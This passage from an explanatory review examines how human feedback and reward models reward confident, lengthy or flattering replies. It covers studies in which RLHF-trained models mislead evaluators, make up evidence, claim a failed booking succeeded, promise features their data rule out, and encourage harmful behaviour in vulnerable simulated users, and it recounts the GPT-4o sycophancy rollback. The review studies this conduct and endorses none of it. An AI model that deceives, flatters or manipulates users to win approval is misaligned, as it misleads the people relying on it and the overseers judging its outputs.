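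One likely reason for the contrast is that Arena voters judge replies to their own messages. Someone who has just defended their behaviour towards a friend has a stake in the answer that a hired annotator doesn't. But the two replies in an Arena vote usually come from different models, and the more agreeable model may also have been better in other ways. The figures therefore show where the preference for agreeable replies is concentrated, but not how much of that preference is due to the agreement itself.

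Sharma and colleagues also ran a test in which they knew the correct answer. They collected 266 misconceptions, such as the belief that the Sun looks yellow from space. For each one, they showed crowdworkers two replies to someone who believed it, one that corrected the mistake and explained why it was wrong, and one that agreed persuasively. Five people judged each pair without internet access. They tended to choose the correction, but did so less reliably for harder misconceptions, meaning those that Anthropic's Claude 2 model had rated as more likely to be true.

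This was a hard test, because the researchers had used a reward model to pick the most appealing of 4,096 attempts at each sycophantic reply. An ordinary wrong answer would be easier to reject. The test was easier in another way, because the crowdworkers didn't hold the misconceptions themselves and had no pride at stake. The person with flu, who wants to hear that the second medicine is safe, is in a worse position to choose well.

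### Confidence and hedging

Raters can only penalise the errors they find. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, had crowdworkers check 900 texts, mostly written by models, for ten kinds of error, while a separate group scored the same texts from 1 to 5 for overall quality. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the overall score most, and factual errors lowered it much less. Refusals are easier to spot than false statements, and the crowdworkers agreed with one another far better about them. Wu and Aji, in *Style Over Substance*, similarly found that among deliberately flawed answers, those with factual errors got better ratings than those that were too short or ungrammatical.

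Hosking and colleagues then varied how confident the replies sounded. In a hidden instruction, they told the models to answer either authoritatively, as if they knew the topic well, or cautiously, as if they didn't. They used other instructions to make the language simpler or more complex. Crowdworkers looked for errors in 1,500 of these replies, and the researchers carefully checked a sample of 300 for each type of error. The table shows the share of replies in which each group found a factual error, leaving out refusals.

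| Instruction to the model | Crowdworkers | Researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Answer cautiously | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No instruction about style | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Answer assertively | 2.2% | 24.6% |

Crowdworkers reported errors more than half as often as the researchers did in the cautious replies, about a fifth as often in the ordinary ones, and less than a tenth as often in the assertive ones. So the replies with the most errors looked the most accurate to crowdworkers. The researchers' figures are rough, since they had perhaps 60 replies for each of five styles and concede that their labels are not strictly unbiased. But for assertive replies, the gap between the crowdworkers' 2% and the researchers' 25% is too wide for sampling error to explain.

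Complex language didn't have this effect. Crowdworkers found about as many factual errors in replies full of long words as in simple ones, and the researchers found fewer.

People can detect confident errors, since the researchers did. The researchers also told the crowdworkers to check facts on Wikipedia or Google. But the crowdworkers earned 60 pence for each pair of replies and a median of more than £13 an hour, which implies that a typical pair took less than three minutes. That is very little time to check two replies for seven kinds of error. Hosking and colleagues suggest using trained and better-motivated annotators. They also found that people who had just checked a reply for errors gave overall scores that reflected those errors more closely, so directing raters' attention to accuracy may help.

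Assertiveness and perceived quality had a correlation of 0.68 in this experiment. People could like assertive replies, or they could describe replies they already like as assertive. *Relying on the Unreliable* (Zhou, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) offers evidence against the simplest version of the first explanation. The researchers searched four datasets behind a public reward model, including HH-RLHF, for expressions of certainty ("I'm 100% certain") and hedges ("I'm not sure, maybe"). Hedges were more common in the texts that raters rejected (5.02%) than in those they chose (4.47%), but expressions of certainty were also slightly more common in rejected texts (2.95% against 2.72%).

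In direct comparisons, raters chose hedged texts 9% less often than plain ones, and they preferred plain texts to emphatically certain ones by a similar margin. A reply therefore does better with raters if it states the answer without expressing doubt or emphasizing certainty. Readers have more trouble noticing missing doubt than emphatic certainty, because the reply makes no explicit claim of confidence that might make them suspicious.

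Some of this penalty on hedging is reasonable. When Zhou and colleagues gave nine models multiple-choice questions, answers that expressed certainty were right 53% of the time and hedged answers only 32%. A rater who couldn't check the facts would have done better, on average, by trusting the more confident answer. But penalizing hedges does harm when a hedge is the most accurate answer a model can give, as with "I can't tell what is in your flu drink".

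### Length, formatting and chatbot rankings

Chatbot Arena turns its votes into a public ranking, so a general liking for some style of reply could push a model up the table without making it any more capable. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024), by the group then running the site, describes a way of adjusting for this. The ordinary ranking gives each model a strength, β, and fits these strengths to the votes with the Bradley–Terry formula. The adjusted ranking adds terms for style:

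P(A beats B) = σ(β_A − β_B + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + γ₃z₃ + γ₄z₄)

The four z's measure how the two replies differ in length, headings, bold text and lists, and each γ is the weight voters appear to give that difference. LMSYS divides each difference by the total for the two replies before putting the features on a common scale, so twenty extra word fragments count far more between replies of 20 and 40 than between replies of 500 and 520. Because the γ terms account for style, the β's estimate how the models would compare if their replies looked alike.

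Length had by far the greatest weight, at 0.249, followed by lists at 0.031. If two responses were otherwise evenly matched, being one unit longer would give a response about a 56% chance of winning, much the same as the largest effects Sharma and colleagues found in HH-RLHF.

These small advantages add up over many votes. Adjusting for style moved Grok-2-mini from 6th place to 18th and GPT-4o-mini from 6th to 11th, while Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th. The top two models kept their places. All of these models are now old, but the pattern makes sense because several models shared 6th place, and a modest bonus for style can change the order of models that close.

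The adjustment may also remove credit that a model deserved. Setting out reasoning step by step makes a reply longer and may also make it better. LMSYS acknowledges that the regression can't separate length that helps from length that merely impresses. Raters seem to draw some distinction, because in Hosking and colleagues' experiment they liked longer replies only up to the point where the replies began to repeat themselves. A numbered list can also help someone with a fever follow instructions. And when the Arena's organisers compared its votes with the judgements of expert raters, the two agreed well, so the crowd can't have been voting on appearance alone.

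### Warmth when correctness is equal

Length and confidence are only indirectly related to seeming to understand someone. The first claim is about paraphrase, validation and sympathy, and few measurements isolate the effect of these on ratings while holding correctness constant.

*Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, by Chen, Chiang and colleagues, offers the closest large-scale evidence. In April 2025 they extended the Arena's style adjustment to emojis and tone, using a language model to sort replies into five classes from very negative to very positive. Very positive replies (enthusiastic and encouraging) beat neutral ones 64% of the time, and positive replies (friendly and supportive) did so 59% of the time.

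Those figures don't control for other features that cheerful replies share. In the full regression, which accounts for length, formatting and the strength of each model, the coefficient was only 0.029 for a very positive tone and −0.026 for a neutral one, compared with 0.238 for length. Voters thus appear to like warmth a little for its own sake, though the analysis doesn't directly measure whether a reply was correct. Enthusiasm is also a poor proxy for empathy. An exuberant reply to someone frightened by a fever would be very positive in tone but would show that the model hadn't understood their fear.

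The regression on HH-RLHF included a better measure. GPT-4 judged which reply was more "empathetic", defined as demonstrating an understanding of the person's emotional state, which is very close to displaying understanding. The regression controlled for truthfulness, as judged by GPT-4. No feature had an effect of more than about six points, so the effect of empathy was no larger than that.

A cleaner method is to write two versions of the same reply. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) did this for five features: length, lists, jargon, vagueness and sycophancy. A language model rewrote a reply to add one feature, then rewrote the result to remove it. The researchers compared the two rewrites, so that any side effects of rewriting would affect both. For sycophancy, they used 100 questions that express an opinion, such as whether modern art is lazy compared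 with classical techniques. Three people judged each pair.

The human judges chose the sycophantic version about half the time. This is the most direct test of the first claim among these studies, and the result counts against it. But the flattery was rather crude, and flattery fails when it is obvious. One sample reply begins "You're absolutely right to ask about exercise!" and goes on to praise the user's insight. The judges had not asked the questions themselves, so the compliments were not addressed to them. They also had to justify each choice in writing, which probably made them more careful than someone pressing thumbs-up at the end of a chat.

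None of this settles how people would judge the same correct advice about paracetamol with and without an accurate sentence about the user's fear.

### From raters to reward models

A reward model can exaggerate the preferences it learned from. Bharadwaj and colleagues gave their matched pairs to four reward models, all trained on Skywork, a widely used collection of preferences. On average, people mildly disliked the five features (a correlation of −0.12 between having more of a feature and winning the vote), while the reward models scored responses with more of them higher (+0.36). On vagueness and jargon, the reward models' scores went against the human majority on more than half of the pairs.

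The training data may be part of the explanation. In a sample of the Skywork data, when only one of two replies contained jargon, annotators had chosen that reply 54.4% of the time. They may have chosen it because experts use technical terms and also tend to be right. A reward model can recognise technical terms more easily than it can check who is right. If it learns to reward the terms themselves, it will favour them even in a pair where they add nothing. The reward models also favoured lists, choosing the version with a list 89.5% of the time, but people liked lists about as much.

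On sycophancy, the reward models chose the flattering version slightly less often than people did, but they disagreed with the human majority on about 41% of the pairs, so they often favoured flattery in different cases. General-purpose language models acting as judges picked the flattering reply much more often, roughly 75 to 85% of the time. Developers still have a strong reason to use such judges, because by one estimate that Dahlgren Lindström and colleagues cite, they cost about a tenth as much as human annotators.

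Zhou and colleagues found an even larger exaggeration with hedging. They used a public reward model to score different ways of introducing the answer to a question about a capital city. Plain statements averaged 4.03, expressions of certainty 0.82, and hedges −1.86. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the 5.9-point gap between plain statements and hedges means that the plain statement should win more than 99% of the time. The human preference in the underlying data was much weaker. These were very short replies on one narrow subject, so the penalty for hedging might be smaller in a longer answer where a hedge is one phrase among many.

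How often the reward model behind Claude 2 favoured persuasive agreement depended heavily on the alternative. When Sharma and colleagues tested it on their 266 misconceptions, it scored the sycophantic reply above a correction without reasons 95% of the time. It usually scored a correction with an explanation above the sycophantic reply, which won only 45% of the time even on the hardest misconceptions. A good explanation also displays understanding, so in this case rewarding that display favoured the truth.

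## Does feedback training make models more convincing without making them more correct?

A rater's weakness for confident or flattering replies does harm only if training makes the model give more of them. Even then, the model might also become more accurate. Researchers can test this by training a model on approval and comparing it with the original on tasks with known answers. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) did this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* and had people judge the results.

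### An experiment with human judges

Wen and colleagues distinguish three kinds of reward. The true reward depends only on whether an answer is correct, which may take several experts with no time limit to establish. The human reward is one person's judgement after a few minutes. The training reward is the automatic score that reinforcement learning increases, such as the output of a reward model. A model can exploit its training reward without fooling anyone. For example, a summarising system that learned to maximise a simple automatic score wrote barely readable summaries. The danger is greater when the training reward fails to penalise the same errors that people overlook, because a trick that raises the score will also fool whoever checks the model.

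The reading task came from QuALITY, a collection of multiple-choice questions about passages of roughly 5,000 tokens (words or word fragments). Wen and colleagues kept two options for each question, the right answer and the most tempting wrong one. The model had to choose one and argue for it. The programming task came from APPS, a collection of difficult coding problems. A program counted as correct only if it passed every test for its problem, with an average of 34 tests per problem.

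Both starting models were small, with seven billion parameters, and had already learned to imitate example solutions through SFT. Wen and colleagues trained them further with proximal policy optimisation, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. For the reading task they did this twice, once with a task-specific reward model trained on people's verdicts on arguments about such passages, and once with a general reward model trained on Chatbot Arena votes.

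For programming, the researchers had too few human verdicts to train a reward model, so they built a simulated rater. In a pilot study, people had judged programs mostly by running a few simple tests of their own, 2.4 on average, so the researchers rewarded the model for passing the two easiest APPS tests for each problem. This is not feedback training in the strict sense, because the reward didn't include any person's judgement. It still imitated human judgement fairly well, with a correlation of 0.59 with the evaluators' verdicts, compared with 0.63 between two evaluators.

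In the human study, 35 freelancers, most of them teachers, writers, editors or students, judged answers to reading questions. They had the passage in front of them and three minutes per question to decide which answer was right. Ten students with Python experience judged programs, with ten minutes for each, and could write and run tests. Both groups earned more for correct verdicts and did not know which version of the model they were judging. Each group covered 250 questions or problems. An evaluator counted as approving an output if they were more than 50% confident that it was correct.

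| | Reading, task-specific reward | Reading, general reward | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in approval (points) | +6.0 | +9.4 | +14.3 |
| Evaluators' error rate | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| False positive rate | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three runs. The false positive rate, or how often people judged wrong outputs to be correct, rose by about 24 points in the reading task and 18 in programming. This rate covers only questions that both versions of the model got wrong, so the increase comes from comparing people's judgments of two wrong outputs for the same question.

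The first two rows also show how much of the extra approval went to wrong answers. Approving a wrong answer raises both the approval rate and the error rate, while approving a right answer raises the approval rate and lowers the error rate. If correctness is constant, the increase in approvals of wrong answers is therefore half the sum of the changes in the two rates. In programming this is about 14 points, nearly all of the increase in approval. With the general reading reward it is about 8 of the 9.4 points. With the task-specific reward, approvals of wrong answers rose by about 11 points and approvals of right answers fell by about 5, leaving those evaluators wrong more than half the time.

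The error rate rose for 71% to 90% of evaluators, depending on the run, so a few gullible evaluators could not have produced this result alone. The evaluators also did not put less effort into judging the trained model. The programming evaluators spent slightly longer on its programs (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests.

As a control, Wen and colleagues repeated the training with the true reward and had people judge 160 of the questions. Correctness improved, and the false positive rate rose much less than in the original training. How persuasive the errors became therefore depended on what the training rewarded, not on reinforcement learning alone.

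The trained model's arguments in the reading task fit well with the idea that feedback training teaches models to seem to understand. Both the starting model and the trained model made up evidence, but the trained model argued consistently, while the starting model's evidence was sometimes irrelevant and it could switch from defending answer A to defending B. In one case, the trained model made up statistics about the economic benefits of free access to research, and an evaluator cited them as the reason for agreeing.

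The programs misled people in a different way. After training, incorrect programs had fewer helper functions and more tangled logic, so evaluators struggled to read them and relied on tests. Some wrong programs passed every test the evaluators wrote. One of these passed only 26.8% of the full set of APPS tests. The starting model's program for the same problem passed 58.3%, but its clear structure let the evaluators find the mistake. This result is evidence that people can be misled when a model learns to satisfy weak checks. It has little bearing on whether people are misled by a model that sounds attentive or knowledgeable, because a program that is hard to read hardly displays understanding.

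### Could the model have learned to be right?

Wen and colleagues presented their findings as a side effect of ordinary RLHF. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll dispute this in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* They had planned to build on the experiment but began to doubt it when their own copies of the trained reading model gave the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time.

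Chandna and colleagues found two problems in the code for the reading task. First, the software cut each story to 482 tokens, less than a tenth of the average length. When they had GPT-4o compare the full and shortened stories, it judged that about 86–88% of the shortened ones lacked enough information to settle the question. Second, the reward model received the question, the two options and the model's argument, but not the story, so it could reward an argument for sounding good but could not check it against the text.

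Together, these problems recreate the earlier worked example, in which the model lacks the information to be right, so we would expect training to have made the arguments more persuasive.

Chandna and colleagues then repeated the training with the general reward model and gave both models the full stories. Llama 2 could not hold texts of that length, so they replaced it with the newer Llama 3.1. They also asked the model to reason before answering, instead of answering first and justifying the choice afterwards, and rewrote the reward model's instructions to distinguish quotations that matched the story word for word from those that did not. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% as the training reward increased, so training on the same kind of score had made the model better at the task.

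This is a strong objection to the size of the original effect, but the retest has gaps. It covered only one of the three runs and did not repeat the human study, so nobody knows how often people would have accepted the 28% of answers that were still wrong. It also changed several things at once. To separate them, Chandna and colleagues brought back the shortened stories and hid the story from the reward model again, but kept the new language model and instructions. Accuracy stayed close to chance, as one would expect, but they no longer found reward hacking, which they define as accuracy falling while the reward rises.

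That last result complicates their explanation, because they attribute the original reward hacking entirely to the missing information, yet the hacking vanished even when the information was missing. The newer model or the new instructions must have made a difference, but the researchers lacked the computing budget to find out which. Their definition is also narrow, since a model that earns a higher reward while its accuracy stays at chance has still gained approval without becoming more correct.

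Wen and colleagues reply in the version of the critique posted on the forum LessWrong in December 2025. They say they made the supervision flawed on purpose, to study what a model learns from raters who make mistakes. They withheld the long article from the reward model because people with little time cannot check one either. They say they never instructed the model to deceive or rewarded deception as such. They add that many developers shorten texts to save computing power, even if the largest companies can avoid it. They concede that where unintended deception begins is debatable.

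The reply makes a stronger case for hiding the story from the reward model than for shortening the story. A rater who can't check everything is realistic, but the evaluators in the human study could consult the passage for three minutes, whereas the reward model never saw the story. A developer who wanted a model to answer questions about a story would hardly give it only the first tenth. The two sides also disagree about whether the paper disclosed the set-up. Its appendix lists the reward model's inputs without the story, but the same table also leaves the story out of the language model's inputs, so a reader could easily take the omission for shorthand. The paper does not mention the shortening.

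In their critique, Chandna and colleagues do not dispute that evaluators accepted more of the trained model's mistakes. The reading experiment shows that training can make wrong answers more convincing when the model can win approval but cannot answer correctly. This can happen in ordinary use, for instance when someone asks about a flu drink without naming it, or when annotators have only a couple of minutes to compare two replies. But the 24-point increase is not an estimate of RLHF's effect when the model and the rater have the material they need.

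The critique applies less to the programming result. The software cut off the problem description in roughly a third of cases and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense code. Chandna and colleagues would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the effect, though they did not rerun that training. The result's main weakness is still that two simple tests replaced a human rater.

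### When the model has the answer

*Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested what models assert when they lack the relevant information and when they have read that a claim is false. Missing information can't explain why a model would still make the claim in the second case. The title comes from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who used "bullshit" for speech produced with indifference to whether it is true. This differs from lying, which requires keeping track of the truth in order to avoid it.

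In their main experiment, an assistant helps a customer choose among three products. The customer wants a particular feature, such as an OLED screen on a television, but can see only the prices. The assistant has a list of product details. For the cheapest product, the researchers listed the feature as present, listed it as absent, or left it out. Across 3,600 scenarios, they compared two small Llama models before and after RLHF aimed at customers' immediate satisfaction. The table below shows how often each model told the customer that the product had the feature.

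| Information in the assistant's table | Llama-3-8b before | Llama-3-8b after | Llama-2-7b before | Llama-2-7b after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature present | 87.5% | 97.8% | 76.5% | 94.5% |
| No information | 20.9% | 84.5% | 22.3% | 79.1% |
| Feature absent | 11.8% | 67.9% | 18.8% | 70.9% |

The strongest evidence is in the bottom row, where both models, after training, promised the feature in about 70% of cases where their own information ruled it out. The assistant's "yes" also became much less useful to the customer. Given that the three situations were equally common, the share of Llama-3-8b's positive claims that had support in the table fell from about 73% before training to 39% after. Meanwhile, more than 80% of the trained model's replies received the highest satisfaction rating.

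Liang and colleagues also wanted to know whether training had confused the models or had only loosened the connection between what they "believed" and what they told customers. To measure belief, they asked the model a multiple-choice question about the feature and recorded the probability p that it gave to the statement being true. They then compared p with the claim y in its reply to the customer, where y is 1 if the model claimed that the statement was true and 0 if it claimed that it was false. The Bullshit Index is

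BI = 1 − |r(p, y)|

where r is the correlation between belief and claim. The index is 0 if claims follow beliefs perfectly and 1 if they are unrelated.

Suppose a model gives five products a 0.9 probability of having the feature and five others a probability of 0.1. If it answers yes for the first five and no for the rest, the correlation is 1 and the index is 0. If it also answers yes for four of the five unlikely products, the correlation falls to 0.33 and the index rises to 0.67. A model that always claimed the opposite of what it believed would also score 0, because its claims would still depend on its beliefs. This is why the formula takes the absolute value of the correlation.

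After RLHF, the index rose by about 0.29 (95% confidence interval 0.22 to 0.36). Liang and colleagues conclude that the model had not become much more confused about the products but had become less committed to reporting its beliefs about them. This conclusion depends on how well the probability of a multiple-choice answer captures a belief, which is debatable. Comparing the model's claim directly with the product table avoids this problem.

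They also counted four kinds of misleading language, with OpenAI's o3-mini model as the judge. Paltering, which means using true statements to create a false impression, increased by 57.8% in the shopping scenarios. Unverified claims increased by 55.6%, empty rhetoric by 39.8% and vague "weasel words" by 26.8%. The increases were much smaller elsewhere, at about 8 to 10% in a wider set of 2,400 advisory scenarios and about 4 to 10% on political questions. Much of what the models learned was apparently specific to selling products to people who couldn't inspect them.

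These counts are also less certain than the rates of false promises. When people labelled the same kinds of text, their agreement was only slightly better than chance (Krippendorff's α between 0.03 and 0.18, where 1 is perfect agreement). The o3-mini judge matched the majority of human labellers 70 to 90% of the time, but a majority is an unreliable standard when labellers disagree so much.

Liang and colleagues estimated how much each kind of language hurt the customers' decisions. Before RLHF, paltering was linked to a loss of 0.49 on the study's scale of how well a purchase served the customer, and after RLHF the loss was 0.89. Empty rhetoric, the fluent language closest to a mere show of knowledge, had no clear effect before or after RLHF. These estimates come from a regression on replies that also differed in other ways, so they can't establish what caused the losses. But they suggest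 that the selective facts were a bigger problem than the enthusiastic tone.

### Training on users' reactions

People usually rate an assistant's reply before they know how its advice turned out, as when a shopper presses thumbs-up before the television arrives. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (November 2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues simulated what repeated training on such ratings might do. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which had already gone through safety training. Another language model played the users and rated the replies, and an algorithm that learns from individual ratings then made well-rated replies more likely. They repeated this cycle several times.

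In one setting, the assistant tried to book a trip, but its booking tool returned an error that the user could not see. Simulated users tended to give bad ratings when the assistant admitted the error, and the assistant learned to report that the booking had succeeded. Sometimes it questioned the trip instead, for example by asking whether the user really wanted to travel in such weather. Claiming success is a clear case of what Lang and colleagues call deceptive inflation.

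In another setting, simulated users talked to the model about problems such as drug use as if it were a therapist. At first, every user rewarded encouragement to do harmful things, which Williams and colleagues considered unrealistic. They then limited this behavior to 2% of users, whose profiles suggested they were gullible or dependent on the chatbot. The model learned to encourage harmful behavior in those users while giving the other 98% appropriate advice. It did so even in a variant that did not describe them as gullible.

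Here, selection was enough to make the model adapt to its audience in a way that may appear motivated, because the rewards differed between two groups and the model could tell them apart. When allowed to write out its reasoning first, the model usually justified the harmful advice as good for the user. The researchers doubted that this reasoning revealed how it had actually chosen the reply.

Scores on public benchmarks for sycophancy and toxicity often did not reflect the change, and when only 2% of users were vulnerable, the difference in scores disappeared. These benchmarks average over general questions, so they are poor at detecting behaviour that depends on a rare kind of user.

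No real people took part, and the simulated users liked harmful replies because Williams and colleagues had designed them to. The experiment therefore shows what a model can learn if some users reward bad advice, but not how many users do. Paid annotators are also harder to target than users in one respect, because the model generally knows nothing about the annotator who will rate it and so can learn only what works on annotators in general.

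Five months later, a real product had a similar problem on a much larger scale. On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update of GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, which about 500 million people used every week. The release was complete the next day. By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI had changed the model's standing instructions in response to the problem. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

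OpenAI published two explanations of GPT‑4o's sycophancy. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, from 29 April, blamed too much attention to short-term feedback for replies that were "overly supportive but disingenuous". *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, from 2 May, added that the model had not only flattered users but also validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

According to the second account, the update combined the thumbs-up and thumbs-down signal with other changes, including better use of memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately, but OpenAI believed that together they weakened the influence of the primary reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

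The earlier formula for the ideal trained model shows how this could happen quite suddenly. Suppose, for illustration, that the primary reward scores a correction half a point above a false validation, while user ratings score the validation one point above the correction. If user ratings have a weight of w and the primary reward has a weight of 1 − w, the correction's lead is

0.5(1 − w) − w = 0.5 − 1.5w.

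The correction's lead disappears when w reaches one third. With β = 0.1 and two replies that are equally common before training, the correction would make up 88% of replies at w = 0.2 but only 27% at w = 0.4. Two small changes in weight could each look harmless but together reverse the model's behaviour. OpenAI has not published its weights, so this is only a possible explanation.

Before release, OpenAI's standard evaluations, which cover mathematics, coding and chat behaviour, generally looked good, and a small share of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. But some expert testers thought the model "felt" slightly off, and several were concerned about its tone. They did not specifically report sycophancy, and no test in the release process measured it. OpenAI released the model on the basis of the positive results and later called this the wrong decision.

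This episode is good evidence that user approval and reply quality can diverge in a deployed product, but weaker evidence about the cause. OpenAI described its explanation as an early assessment. It did not report what happened when it removed the user ratings but kept the other changes, and it did not publish figures for correctness before and after the update. A model can become more flattering without getting more facts wrong, which would be consistent with the good results on standard evaluations.

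### Comparisons from 2026

Companies rarely release intermediate versions of their commercial models, but some developers of open models do, which lets researchers measure the same model before and after each stage of training. Several comparisons from 2026 looked for the origin of sycophancy this way, and their results do not support the simple explanation that preference training creates it.

*Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) found that in three families of open models, OLMo 3, Tülu 3 and SmolLM3, the finished model was more sycophantic than the one that had only gone through pretraining. But preference training was not the main reason. In one test, it made SmolLM3 and Tülu 3 less likely to give in to a user who pushed them towards a wrong answer. It raised the rate at which OLMo 3 gave in by 3.3 percentage points, a relative increase of 5.5%. In tests of agreement with users' opinions,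 preference training increased agreement modestly or not at all.

*Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports quite a different result for one of the same models. In the seven-billion-parameter version of OLMo 3, the rate of sycophantic agreement more than doubled after direct preference optimisation, and the increase persisted through later training on checkable answers. The two findings do not necessarily conflict, because the tests measured different behaviour, and a model may change a lot in one respect and very little in another. The difference between the tests shows in the figures in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, which imply that OLMo 3 already gave in about 60% of the time before preference training, a rate too high to double.

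The doubling is also hard to attribute to human approval, because OLMo 3's preference data did not come from people choosing the reply they liked. For 125,000 pairs, the developers treated a large model's reply as better than a much smaller model's. For another 125,000, a GPT model judged the replies. Training on only the large-versus-small pairs led to more sycophantic agreement than training on only the GPT-judged pairs. OLMo 3 apparently learned to agree with users from some difference between the strong and weak models' replies, even though no rater had rewarded agreement in those pairs.

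Results also differ across model sizes. *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (2026) scored several models before and after their full course of training on their tendency to adopt a user's opinion. By one measure, the score rose from 0.26 to 0.49 in the seven-billion-parameter OLMo 3 and from 0.13 to 0.37 in an eight-billion-parameter Meta model. By another measure, it fell from 0.20 to 0.09 in a 70-billion-parameter Meta model. For a 32-billion-parameter OLMo 3, the score rose slightly by one measure and fell by the other. These comparisons include supervised fine-tuning as well as preference training, so they can't isolate the effect of feedback.

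*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) points out that studies that find an increase in sycophancy after preference training often leave it unclear whether the cause is the learned reward, the algorithm that optimizes it, or an interaction between them. Wen and colleagues' control run still gives the clearest answer, because the same algorithm had a much weaker effect on people when it optimized the true reward.

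The 2026 comparisons are evidence against the idea that preference training reliably makes models much more sycophantic. But they measure how often a model agrees with its users, not how often people accept its mistakes. Preference training could make a model better at arguing for a wrong answer without making it more sycophantic.

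## When a model shows understanding, does it understand?

Anyone with the passage or the product list can check an answer against it, but there is nothing comparable for checking a sympathetic reply. A reader who feels understood can't easily tell whether the model grasped their situation or only produced the right sort of sentence, and models are very good at writing sympathetic replies.

### How readers rate a model's empathy

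In a 2026 review by Ong and colleagues, readers rated models' replies as more empathic than people's across all 19 effect sizes. The pooled effect was g = 0.54, so the average model reply scored about half a standard deviation higher than the average human one. If the ratings follow bell curves of equal width, a randomly chosen model reply would score higher than a randomly chosen human reply about 65% of the time.

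Gueorguieva, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses*, cite this review and report a similar result. They collected 101 Reddit posts from people seeking support and hired 27 writers with degrees in psychology or a related field to answer as a close friend would. Three models also answered the posts. Five hundred raters, who didn't know who had written each reply, gave the human replies an average of 3.71 out of 5 for empathy and the models' replies between 4.14 and 4.20.

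Readers rate the same reply lower when researchers tell them that an AI wrote it. The drop must come from what readers believe about the author, perhaps that a machine has no feelings to share. This effect probably matters little in feedback training, because an annotator who compares two model replies can mark both down and still prefer the more empathic one.

Users also tend to be more satisfied with assistants that seem empathic. Shayegani, Suh and colleagues (2025), in *From Measurement to Expertise*, analysed 672 conversations between people and AI assistants. Participants reported how empathic the assistant had seemed and how satisfied they were, and the two correlated at 0.64. This doesn't establish which came first, because someone whose problem has just been resolved may remember the assistant as kinder than it was. People wanted much more empathy in distressing situations than when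 learning a skill or thinking through a work assignment.

### A template for sympathy

Gueorguieva and colleagues wanted to know what in the text readers were responding to. They defined ten tactics: emotional expression, validation, paraphrasing, empowerment, reappraisal, self-disclosure, information, advice, offers of help and questions. Coders marked the phrases in a reply that used each tactic, and counted neighbouring phrases with the same tactic as one. Writing each tactic as a letter turns any reply into a string of letters. Here is how they would code an invented reply to the person with flu.

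| Phrase | Tactic | Letter |
|---|---|---|
| "I'm so sorry" | Emotional expression | X |
| "you've had a fever all day." | Paraphrasing | P |
| "It's understandable that" | Validation | V |
| "you're scared." | Paraphrasing | P |
| "Check the packet before you take the flu drink," | Advice | A |
| "because many flu remedies contain paracetamol." | Information | I |
| "You're not alone in this." | Validation | V |
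| "If the fever lasts, call a doctor." | Advice | A |

The reply becomes XPVPAIVA. Gueorguieva and colleagues searched such strings for a common pattern and arrived at this one, in the notation that programmers call regular expressions:

`^X?[PV]+[XE]?[AIP]+[VXER]+[AIP]+[VXER]+[AIP]+`

The caret marks the start of the reply. Square brackets stand for any one of the letters inside them, a plus sign means one or more in a row, and a question mark means at most one. E is empowerment ("you've got this") and R is reappraisal ("it wasn't your fault"). The pattern describes a reply that may open with sympathy, then mixes paraphrase and validation, may add some encouragement, and then alternates between practical and comforting passages. The researchers also count replies that end after completing a shorter version of the pattern, as the invented reply does.

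The template fitted 83 to 90% of the models' replies, depending on the model, and 40% of the hired writers' replies. In the model replies it fitted, it accounted for 85 to 92% of the tactics. Gueorguieva and colleagues had built the template from these same replies, so they then tried it on three newer models' replies to a larger set of 1,000 posts. It fitted 60 to 83% of these replies and covered 81 to 91% of each, but it fitted only 6.4% of the top-voted human comments under the same posts.

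The template is looser than it looks, however, because after the opening, seven of the ten tactics can come in almost any order. These seven make up its practical set (A, I, P) and its comforting set (V, X, E, R). Replies fail to fit mostly because they open unusually or use one of the three tactics that the template omits, which are self-disclosure, offers of help and questions. Reddit commenters talked about their own lives in 68% of comments, and that alone would exclude many of them. The opening is more distinctive, as the shortest version of the template, which ends with the first stretch of advice, fitted 62 to 88% of the newer models' replies but only 12% of the comments.

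The coding of the second set is also rougher. A Claude model did it, and its labels matched the human coders' labels only moderately well (an average F1 score of 0.70, where 1 is perfect, and 0.59 for validation).

Almost every model reply contained a paraphrase (97 to 100% in the first study and 95 to nearly 100% in the second), but so did 91% of the hired writers' replies. Restating what someone has said is good practice among people who have studied psychology, so it would be odd to hold it against a model. A reply can also follow a formula and still be suitable, just as a doctor has good reason to ask about allergies before every prescription.

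The letters don't show whether a reply is any good. If the invented reply had said, "Go ahead and take the flu drink, because it's a different medicine," coders would still mark the first half as advice and the second half as information, because they mark what a phrase does and don't check its facts. The dangerous reply and the safe one would both be coded XPVPAIVA. The study therefore establishes that models make much the same moves for very different troubles, but not whether the content of those moves suits the person. A paraphrase, for example, might pick out the one detail that matters or copy the first line of the post.

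The study also can't show where the template came from, because all six models were finished assistants and the researchers had no earlier versions to compare them with. Human writing is one plausible source, since the models favored the tactics in almost the same order as the hired writers did (correlations of 0.94 to 0.98). SFT examples or annotators' choices could have narrowed that human range to a single routine, but the data don't distinguish between these possibilities.

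In the first study, only between 1 and 11% of the models' replies included questions. This may be partly because the researchers asked each model for a single reply of 100 to 150 words, which nobody was going to answer. A fairer test would need to involve a conversation.

### Checking before answering

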